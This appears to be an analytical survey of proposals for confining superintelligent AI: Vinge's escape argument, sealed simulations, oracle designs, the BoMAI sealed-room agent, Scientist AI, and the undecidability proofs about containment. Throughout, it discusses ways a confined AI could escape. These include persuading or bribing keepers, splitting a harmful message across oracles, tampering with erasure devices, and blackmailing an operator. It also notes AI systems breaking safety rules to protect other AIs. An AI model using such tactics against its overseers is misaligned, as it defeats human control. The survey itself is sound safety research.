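Drexler later proposed keeping machines ignorant, so that they would lack the knowledge to give the kind of advice Vinge had in mind. This suits abstract work best. A machine that has seen only theorems, and that sends out only proofs, would struggle to give such advice.

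As for the wish to leave, Vinge did not think a machine had to have human resentments. Later in the essay he discussed enhancing human intelligence instead of building machines, and worried that humans had evolved to regard competition "in a deadly light". He thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign.

A machine could still escape without resenting its confinement. More computers and data are useful for almost any task, so a machine trying hard to do its task may seek them for that reason alone. Babcock and colleagues imagine a machine that breaks out of its video game only to get a higher score. Vinge's word "incidentally" fits this kind of escape, where advice that solves the masters' problem also connects the machine to the outside.

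Another reply is that the keepers don't know what the machine wants, and would hardly need to confine it if they knew it was content. This is a good reason to confine the machine, but it doesn't help show that confinement will fail. To show that, Vinge needed evidence that the machine was likely to send the dangerous advice, and the only evidence he offered was his readers' sense of what they would do in its place.

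### Rules that cost too much

Vinge called a machine that obeyed Asimov's Laws a wonderful dream. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could satisfy every "safe wish (whatever that means)" and still have 99.9% of its time left over. But he doubted that people would keep building such machines when they could build more capable ones.

Vinge did not explain why safe rules must make a machine less capable, but a strict rule against harming anyone shows how they might. Under such a rule, the machine has to predict the consequences of its actions and refuse to act when it can't. It would also refuse a lot of valuable work, because nearly every new drug or bridge has some chance of hurting somebody. If people relax the rule to get that work done, they also allow some of the harm.

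However, some rules do little to make a machine less useful to its owner. A rule against deceiving the owner forbids nothing the owner wants, and most buyers would probably pay more for a machine that reliably followed it. Owners may be less willing to keep rules that protect everybody else from them. A trading firm might make more money with a machine that is free to mislead other firms, and an army might prefer a weapon with fewer restraints on its use of force. So Vinge's premise is too broad as he stated it, especially in the *Whole Earth Review* version, where it covers "any rules strict enough to be effective". Competition mainly discourages the rules that protect outsiders, which are also the rules people would most want to keep if a single machine could endanger everyone.

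The argument also depends on rivals being close behind. A developer with a long lead could accept a less capable machine for a while, much as Drexler hoped that a leading force could use its lead to take precautions. Even if Vinge is right about competition, the machine with rules is still safe to use. The danger comes from machines that others build without rules, and the rules on the first machine don't protect its owner from those.

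### Fast minds and better minds

The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman, since he thinks faster than his masters but no better. Vinge remarked that such a mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks outside would be about 57,500 years in the house.

Vinge did not say there what would burn the mind out, but near the end of the essay he argues that a mind has to grow to live forever. Within a few thousand years, he says, a mind that stayed the same would be more like a looping tape than a person. He used the same image in a *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), and said that humans do not have enough depth to take advantage of 10,000 years. At a million times human speed, 10,000 years take less than four days. By that standard the confined mind would go stale within the first week, so "a few weeks" may be an overestimate.

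The masters could not wait for this to happen, because an escape plan that takes the prisoner five years takes less than three minutes of their time. But they would have to replace him regularly, presumably from a saved copy, and each replacement would erase any plans he had made.

Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He thought the dog's mind he imagined running at high speed might give a different result if somebody had "cleverly rewired" it first. The important thing, then, is how a mind is organized. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allow. He also expected that they could copy and merge parts of themselves, and that a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem.

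Vinge applied the distinction to uploads, copies of human minds running on computers, in a September 1998 email discussion. In a post collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he wrote that speeding up uploads gives "only weak superhumanity". The uploads would not become much greater within themselves, although people outside would still see a form of superhumanity. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described the stronger possibility as creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. He said that what follows their arrival is as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

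Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence wrongly assumed the weak kind, which only thinks faster than people do. The difference matters greatly for confinement. If a machine is only faster than its keepers, they can pause it, and a hundred people with a month to spare can make up for its head start. But pausing does little if the keepers could not follow the machine's reasoning in any amount of time, just as a hundred dogs given a month would not find the mistake in the plans for a bridge.

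Vinge's example describes a fast mind, not a strongly superhuman one. It is convincing because readers can imagine what they would do if they were confined to the house, but nobody can do this for a mind as far above theirs as theirs is above a dog's. Vinge seems to have expected readers to conclude that if a fast mind could get out, a better one certainly could. That is plausible, but a better mind in the same house would still have the same narrow channel and the same shortage of facts about its masters. It might infer much more from a hundred words than a person could, but how much more is unknown, and the argument that a strongly superhuman mind would escape depends on it.

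### Vinge's later remarks

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay, and thirteen did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and the discussion then continued for two weeks on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about using technology to overcome human limits. Good and Drexler were invited but were not among the thirteen, so Vinge did not have to answer Drexler there.

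Critics most often objected to Vinge's claim that people could not understand superhuman minds. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favored the strong version of his claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. It would make decisions based on a vast amount of unconscious processing, so the creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

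If so, keepers could follow a conversation with the machine, which is more than Vinge's comparison with the dog suggests. But people are bad at explaining their intuitions, and a machine of this kind might be too. It might explain its advice honestly and still leave out most of what produced it, and the keepers would then be checking the explanation instead of the reasons.

Hal Finney, another participant, argued that even insects predict some human behavior. A butterfly that avoids large animals has a crude model of people as possible threats, and the model often works. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about posthuman minds without coming close to understanding them. This seems right but doesn't help much with confinement, because keeping a person captive would take a far better model than the butterfly needs to avoid one.

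Vinge also ranked the ways the Singularity might come about, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very sudden transition arising from "fine-grained distribution", a network of many small computers. Second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage very complex software. Confinement would not work in the first scenario, because a mind that emerges across a network is never in one building that could be sealed off. In 1993 he had also expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. Researchers who don't expect a superintelligence are unlikely to have confined it securely.

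He does not seem to have reopened the case against confinement. His 2003 notes, which range from software complexity to chess, do not mention the house or the rules. In one, he considers how suddenly the Singularity might arrive. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and he thought this would be very hard to plan for. He thought the most nightmarish form was an arms race between two nations, each with its own secret project. They might squeeze decades' worth of espionage into the last few hours and surrender human judgment along the way. A "soft takeoff" would take decades or more and leave room for careful experiments. On this account, the masters would soon lose patience if the transition were sudden.

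In April 2005 Vinge told a computing conference that his scenario was "a little extreme", though he still considered it the most likely future that was not a disaster (Vinge, 2005). That September, in slides for another talk, he called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" and repeated that there were good arguments that banning research would not be useful (Vinge, 2005). He did not mention confinement. He hoped for intelligence amplification, which means using computers and biology to make people more intelligent. This might let researchers keep up as events accelerated, and so give them some control over what happened.

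In 1993 Vinge was not sure that this was any safer, and he warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". In 2005 he passed on a similar objection from his friend Mike Gannis, that people carry millions of years of bloody evolutionary history in their brains, while machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted that the danger Gannis described was real, and suggested encouraging public research and spreading the benefits as widely as possible.

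## The case for a machine that only answers questions

Several writers accept most of Vinge's objection but still want to build a box. They agree that a machine far better at thinking than people could probably escape any enclosure if it tried. But a box might hold a less capable machine for long enough to be worth building, and the builders might ensure that even a very capable machine would gain nothing by escaping. Most of these proposals allow the machine only to answer questions.

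### Chalmers's sealed worlds

David Chalmers described his version at a conference in New York in 2009. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he discussed four ways of producing ever more intelligent machines and thought simulated evolution was the most likely to work. He also thought it was the safest, because it could take place inside a virtual reality that people create and monitor.

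In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His ideal was to create such machines in a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. They would be free to do as they liked there, while their makers watched them in many different environments before deciding whether to give them access to the real world.

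Chalmers then withdrew most of this, because a system that nobody can observe is no use, and observing it already lets some information out of the box. The observers can also open the box, so the machine only has to give them a reason to, for instance by telling them how many lives it could save in the coming days. He thought an AI++ could work out from human psychology exactly what to say. Refusing to talk to it wouldn't help much if it had read human texts, because it could still behave in ways that led its observers to let it out.

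The keepers have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They can't do this completely, because the quirks of the simulated world they design are clues about them. Chalmers joked that the inhabitants might start an "unintelligent design" movement, searching their world for evidence of their creators' weaknesses. He concluded that an AI++ that wants to escape almost certainly will.

Chalmers was about as pessimistic as Vinge about a strongly superhuman machine. He was more hopeful about the machines that come before it, and expected at least an initial period in which people could observe them without giving up control. If people liked what they saw, they could remove the barriers one at a time. If not, they could leave the machines in isolation, or slow the simulation while they worked on other systems in other virtual worlds. He doubted that they could simply switch it off, because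 doing so would be a form of genocide if the inhabitants were conscious.

Simulating a whole physical world would take an enormous amount of computing. Chalmers suggested a version that needs less, with simple physics and the minds running as separate programs. The inhabitants would find no brains in their own bodies, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are different substances. They would also find it harder to access and improve their own thinking, which would slow an intelligence explosion inside the box, and Chalmers thought that might not be a bad thing.

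The keepers can use this scheme to learn something about a machine's character, but not to get a cure for a disease. A machine that has never heard of people can't help with their illnesses, and telling it about people would break the rule against letting information in. The keepers also have to stop before an AI+ turns into an AI++. Chalmers suggested that the time to decide might be when the machines start to design others as intelligent as themselves, but the keepers could easily notice this too late.

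Chalmers considered a different kind of limit, an AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He thought it might be less risky in responsible hands and a useful first step. But he doubted it was feasible and expected somebody to eventually build autonomous machines anyway, so he said no more about it.

### What an oracle is

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this kind of machine in detail. It defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The attraction is that a machine with no limbs, no internet connection and a single text channel gives its keepers much less to guard than a robot does.

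But an oracle's answers still affect the world when people act on them. An oracle might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes or threaten its keepers. It might also give a series of harmless-looking answers that change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release. So Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered several kinds of precaution together: restricting what the oracle can physically reach and what it knows, resetting it between questions, setting rules for the people who talk to it, and trying to give it motives that make escape unattractive.

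These precautions partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Walls keep a machine from acting directly but don't stop it from persuading people. A reset disrupts a plan that needs several conversations but doesn't protect against a single very persuasive answer. Good motives would make the walls unnecessary, but nobody can be sure of having instilled them, so it makes sense to keep the walls. Confinement is then one of several layers, meant to limit the damage if the others fail.

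Like Drexler's checkers, the layers add much safety only if they fail independently. A keeper who has come to trust the machine can skip the reset, ignore the rules and plug in the cable, so persuading the keeper might defeat three layers at once. *Thinking inside the box* therefore warns that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

### Picking from a fixed list

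Armstrong later worked with Xavier O'Rourke on oracles that would be safe even under very bad assumptions. Their paper, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), assumes that the machine is arbitrarily intelligent, that it prefers escape to anything else, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its escape. An oracle free to choose any answer will give one that lets it escape, so its keepers can either prevent it from giving such an answer or remove its reason for doing so.

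A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that its keepers have written and judged unable to free the machine. A choice among 1,024 options carries 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. Written English is so predictable that it carries very roughly one bit per character, so a 6,000-word report carries about 36,000 bits.

A larger number of possible answers gives the machine more room for persuasion. It also makes it impossible for the keepers to examine every answer before they ask the question, which is easy with a short list.

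| What the oracle may send | Bits | Possible answers | Time to examine them all, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| A choice from a short list | 5 | 32 | 32 minutes |
| A choice from a longer list | 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| A choice from a very long list | 20 | about 1 million | nearly 9 working years |
| A 6,000-word report | about 36,000 | a number with over 10,000 digits | impossible |

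Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention a shortcut, in which the keepers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow anything shorter. This seems much less safe than reading the list, because nobody knows how long that message is.

Combining short answers into a long one can be unsafe even when the keepers have examined every short answer. Suppose they trust 5-bit answers but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They have examined the 32 answers available to each oracle, but none of the 1,024 combinations, and each oracle might send half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that acts to increase its future rewards could do the same over successive answers, so each answer has to be a separate episode whose reward doesn't depend on later ones.

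The keepers can safely get an answer in parts if they can check each part before they ask for the next. To find a faulty component among 1,024, they could first ask the oracle which of 32 panels contains the fault, and have an engineer test that panel. They would then reward the oracle, shut it down, and ask a new one which of the panel's 32 components is faulty. This method wouldn't work for a password, because the keepers can't check half of a password on its own.

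Questions about the future are harder, because the keepers read the answer and may change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. They suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the company that the oracle chose. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Suppose company A would rise 5% if the oracle stayed silent and company B would rise 1%, but a public recommendation adds 10 points to either. If the oracle names A, A comes first, and if it names B, B comes first. Both answers earn full marks, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the one that would have been true anyway.

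The good questions are therefore those whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it, such as where the fault in a circuit is. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow for vaguer questions, such as which research project to fund. The keepers could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if only in the keepers' opinion.

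This design protects people from the machine escaping but not from a bad recommendation. A drug whose harm appears only after the trial ends scores as well as a safe one, so the oracle could recommend it without intending harm.

### Answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle removes the reason for sending a dangerous answer. Before anyone sees the answer, a random device decides whether to hide it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding an erasure. Usually there is no erasure, so the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. In the rare case of an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer for accuracy. The reward is

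R = I_E × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity that the question is about, and S is a scoring rule that gives its best average score to an honest estimate. I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. One such rule is S = −(F − o)², which penalizes the oracle by the square of its error.

Suppose that health officials ask how many people in their city will be in hospital with flu on February 1. There is a 1% chance of an erasure. If nobody reads the answer, the number will be either 400 or 600, with equal probability. The mean is 500 and the variance is 10,000, so the oracle's average reward for answering o is

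−0.01 × (10,000 + (500 − o)²).

The oracle's expected reward is −100 if it answers 500 and −200 if it answers 400. Even if answering 731 would somehow cause the officials to release the machine, the expected reward for that answer would be about −634. The oracle would still answer 500, because release would earn it nothing. Release would happen only in cases where the reward is already fixed at zero, and in the other cases 731 is a bad estimate.

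Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the officials read the forecast of 500 patients, organize a vaccination campaign and perhaps end up with 300. The forecast is then 200 too high, but it has served the officials' purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, whereas an oracle that aims to give the answer most likely to come true may choose a self-fulfilling one.

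Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. When the public saw it, the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, if a company's fixed profit was 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company made 7.8. With training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because it was predicting the profit each company would have made if nobody had seen the prediction.

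An oracle rewarded for its public accuracy would have learned to predict 10.5 for the same company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That would have been worse, because the oracle would have made its prediction perfectly accurate by producing nearly half of the profit itself. The experiment shows how the reward works, but the network could only output a number for one of 26 companies and had no way to manipulate anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

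The counterfactual oracle can give long answers, unlike the low-bandwidth one, but the automatic system has to be able to score them. This suits forecasts of prices, weather or hospital admissions. It works for "Will this treatment succeed?" only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure and the result reaches the scoring system. It works badly for "Design a treatment", because after an erasure nobody knows what to test. An automated laboratory could make and test the hidden treatment, but then the answer would affect the world while the oracle could still be rewarded for it, which the oracle's setup is supposed to prevent.

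After an erasure, the keepers must also not put the same question to a second oracle, however urgently they need the answer. If the first oracle expects them to, its best answer is a prediction of a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer and may have been manipulated by it. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if 1% of answers are erased, it takes about 50,000 questions to give it 500 erasures to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the machine uses for planning. People would then lose no answers, but they would have to trust the machine's model of a world they never observe.

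Another weakness is the device that causes the erasures. Under the scoring rule above, the oracle expects to lose points when there is an erasure and loses none otherwise, so it would benefit from breaking the device. A rule with positive scores would instead give it a reason to cause erasures. The keepers therefore still need a good enclosure, at least around the device and the scoring system, so that the machine cannot influence either.

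### The agent in the sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a reinforcement learner, a program that learns which actions earn it rewards. A very capable reinforcement learner might seize control of its own rewards and then remove anybody who could interfere. In the paper's version, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a person reads the machine's answer and rewards it, but the machine is designed to pursue only rewards given before that person can do anything outside.

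BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It tries to maximize its total reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is zero. If the machine drives the operator out after step 40 of a 100-step episode, it gets no reward for the last 60 steps.

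Anything the machine causes outside the room therefore happens too late to earn it a reward. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, who wants to get out of the house, BoMAI has no incentive to affect the outside world. It might well have an incentive to gain power inside the room, but little power is available there.

Cohen and colleagues proved two main things about this agent. One is that it eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes while it is learning and steps in less and less often. In symbols,

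lim inf (V_B − V_H) ≥ 0 with probability 1,

where V_B and V_H are the rewards that BoMAI and the mentor can expect in an episode, and the limit is over an endless series of episodes. The proof assumes that the agent starts out giving some probability, however small, to the true description of its environment and of the mentor's behavior. To satisfy this, it has to consider something like every possible computer program as a theory of the world. Cohen and colleagues expect that it would do far better than humans, but they did not prove that.

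The other result, about ambition, is harder because the agent has to learn how its situation works. It might form the theory that its reward is whatever number is in a certain memory cell, then trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that leads somebody to change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits everything the agent has seen just as well as the harmless theory that its reward is what the operator gives it.

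To make the agent prefer the harmless theory, Cohen and colleagues penalize theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a theory that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The dangerous theory needs more memory because it has to track the outside world as well as the room, whereas the harmless one can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

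Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the computer and that, among sufficiently accurate theories, the dangerous ones always need more memory than the true one. They then prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless theories for good approaches 1. The guarantee is only asymptotic, as the paper's title says, so it gives no date by which the agent will have become safe. For the period before that, they offer only informal arguments. They expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That sounds right for a machine that starts with no knowledge, but less so for one that has already been taught a great deal about the world.

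Their evidence for the assumption about memory is slight, and they describe it only as a proof of concept. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simple learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

BoMAI could work on any question whose answer the operator can judge before opening the door, such as a mathematical argument or a research plan. Cohen and colleagues think BoMAI might propose groundbreaking cancer research if the operator types in enough data about the disease. But a trial of a new drug would happen outside, after the episode ends, so the operator has to reward the proposal based on how it looks. They admit that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference.

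They do not regard this as a catastrophe, since people who discover a wrong answer can come back better informed and ask the machine to argue against its next proposal. This is reasonable for answers whose faults appear gradually and do limited harm, but less reassuring for a design that fails badly on first use. An agent that doesn't care about the outside world won't try to avoid a disaster there, even though it won't plan one.

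They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to harm the outside world unless the operator gives it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the harm afterwards. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. The operator would then also lose any good answers the agent might have given.

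The agent is also impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, claims the same result and again concedes that the algorithm is impractical. It argues that a design for unambitiousness will quickly become relevant once people find a practical way to approximate general intelligence.

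### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The agent in the sealed room and Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles all have goals, which their designers try to make harmless. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present-day AI, would rather build a machine without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, introduces such a machine as "Scientist AI". The paper defines an agent as having intelligence, goals and some means of acting on the world. Scientist AI would have only intelligence. People could use it to help with research, or as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do.

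Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument so far for its safety, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The group includes Michael Cohen, the lead author of the sealed-room design. They point out that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that was already formed. They instead want to train the machine inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

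The central part is a Predictor. It takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The ideal answer is what a perfect reasoner would reach by applying the rules of probability to a fixed body of data. The system works in three stages.

Before training, software sorts the data into facts and claims. A measurement can count as a fact, but most text is entered as a record that somebody wrote it, with the source and the date. The Predictor therefore learns that a company announced its drug was safe, or that a person wrote that they would do anything to avoid being shut away. It can use both records to work out what the world is like, without taking the company's claim as true or adopting the writer's wishes. An ordinary language model learns to continue such texts, which Bengio and colleagues think plausibly teaches it human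 drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain cases of AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AIs, although doing so did not help with the user's goal.

The Predictor then trains on this fixed data. The effects of its answers on the world must not influence its training, so it gets no credit if users like a prediction or if a prediction makes itself come true. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training, and it rules out the usual practice of rewarding a model for answers that people like.

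When someone asks a question, separate software determines whether to release the answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and it withholds the answer if release raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 1,000 with it. The log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer and a threshold of 3 would allow it.

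The Predictor judges its own answers for harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in training favors such a pattern. This argument, like the one for Drexler's checkers, is much weaker if a common cause could produce all the errors. The theorem puts a small upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, provided that dangerous ones are rare to begin with and that training doesn't happen to favor them. Most disagreement about this design will probably be about those two conditions.

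An older objection is that an intelligent machine must have goals. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the argument that few of a machine's many possible beliefs are correct, so it needs a process to select the correct ones, and that process has a goal. This is true, but a goal of that kind need not be dangerous. Adjusting beliefs to fit a fixed set of data is different from changing the world to fit the beliefs. The danger would come from a machine that tried to acquire more data and computers to make its beliefs more accurate. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by never rewarding any effect of acquiring them.

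They are fairly frank about the gaps. They state what the software that separates facts from claims has to achieve, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Their safety argument covers a Predictor that has developed hidden goals, but not honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power, or people who use an honest Predictor to do harm. It also measures danger by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the data, so the guardrail will miss any hazard the data don't hint at.

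Scientist AI can answer a wider range of questions than the other designs because it can assess almost any statement that is true or false. It can estimate how likely a given molecule is to cure a disease, without anyone having to wait for an erasure or stay in a sealed room. But it has to be given the molecule, and Bengio and colleagues leave the creative work of proposing one to separate software, which people can inspect and which needs the Predictor's approval.

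This kind of search tends to turn up the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the software proposes a million molecules, of which ten work, and the Predictor wrongly gives high scores to one in 10,000 of the rest. About 100 bad molecules will then score as well as the ten good ones, so a chemist who picks a high scorer at random has about a 9% chance of getting one that works. A perfectly calibrated Predictor would lower its scores to account for this, but a real one is only approximately calibrated.

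The separate software can also reintroduce goals. As with Drexler's services, people could build an agent from the Predictor by adding a program that repeatedly queries it for the action that best serves some goal and then takes that action. The agent's safety depends on whether its owner keeps the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor this way. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, in which the Predictor might estimate the consequences of a proposed software patch while independent checks and operational controls cover the rest.

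## The case that control cannot be guaranteed at all

The designs for question-answering machines all depend on conditions that might fail. One needs a device that the machine can't tamper with, and another needs a training process that doesn't favor dangerous machines. A better design might need fewer conditions, but some computer scientists argue that no design could come with a guarantee, and several claim to have proved it. The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The theorem is correct, but it covers much less than the title suggests.

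### The halting problem

The proof starts from a result that Alan Turing published in 1937. Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, which will happen. Running the program answers the question only if the program stops, because someone who has waited a year can't tell whether it will stop the next day.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that it is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose that such a program existed, called Halt. A programmer could then write another, Contrary, which runs Halt on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of whatever Halt predicts. If Halt predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Halt predicts that it will run forever, it stops. Halt is wrong either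 way, so it can't exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halt to a library catalog that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalog fails as soon as one author looks up their own entry and does the opposite.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and his co-authors describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They then imagine two programs for controlling it. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks R if the result is "true" and lets it run if "false". Harm mustn't hurt anyone while it runs, so it has to simulate R in isolation.

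The proof shows that nobody can write Harm:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
3. T has no contact with the outside world, so it harms nobody by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether T halts on I.
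5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can do that, so Harm can't exist.

For example, T might check each even number above 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To decide whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

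Alfonseca and colleagues extend the proof to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and can do at least one harmful thing. Predicting whether the machine will do harm then includes all the undecidable cases, so they conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem. The theorem would hold even on their generous assumption that people have already defined harm in a precise programming language.

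### A perfect gatekeeper and a cautious one

The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". A concrete bunker with no data line doesn't qualify, because it stops all actions, harmless as well as harmful. The theorem therefore rules out an automatic gatekeeper that is right about every program, but it has no bearing on whether physical confinement would work.

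This distinction easily gets lost. The Max Planck Society's press text for the paper was titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, and in it co-author Iyad Rahwan calls the containment algorithm "unusable". *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, described the simulations that strict containment needs as "infeasible", which the 2021 version changed to "impossible".

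A checker that errs only on the side of caution is usable. It answers "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and the keepers treat "don't know", or no answer by a deadline, as a refusal. Such a checker never has to solve the halting problem. The harmful routine is visible in HaltHarm's code, for instance, so the checker can reject the program without finding out whether the routine would ever run. It will also reject the harmless versions, in which T runs forever, but those rejections matter little.

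In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) considers any fixed checker that never approves a case that breaks the rules. He proves that, above a certain level of complexity, the checker cannot approve some cases that obey them. Keepers who relied on such a checker might therefore have to refuse acceptable designs for the complicated work that people want a superintelligence to do. They could ask the machine to send a proof of safety with each design, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but the proof would cover only the harms they had been able to define.

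Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, describes the choice more generally. A system is aligned if it reliably pursues the objectives people intended. Agarwal proves that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), general (it covers every possible input) and tractable (it runs in a reasonable time) all at once, though any two are possible. Keepers who insist on soundness can still choose between checking slowly and checking only a limited range of inputs.

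### One machine instead of every machine

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that the undecidability of the halting problem extends to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly sort all programs by that behavior, whether it is harming people or printing the letter X.

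But engineers only have to understand the program they are about to run, not sort all programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable despite Rice's theorem. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. As for the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, its designers could build it to run only some. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out.

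Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence couldn't be restricted in this way, because to help with problems like epidemics and climate change it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as input. The disagreement is then about engineering, specifically whether a machine can be simple enough in structure to analyze and still capable enough to be worth building. CSER is right that the theorem doesn't answer this question, but CSER's reply doesn't answer it either. CSER also concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

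The theorem also applies to programs with no intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, because machines that learn and adapt are harder to predict. That seems reasonable, but it is a separate argument that doesn't depend on the halting problem.

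Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that people could not fully control even a machine of human ability, because it would be equivalent to a person, and nobody can control a person in all circumstances. Prisons cannot guarantee that nobody will ever escape, but most prisoners stay in prison. Alfonseca also said that if machines never reach human ability, the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise".

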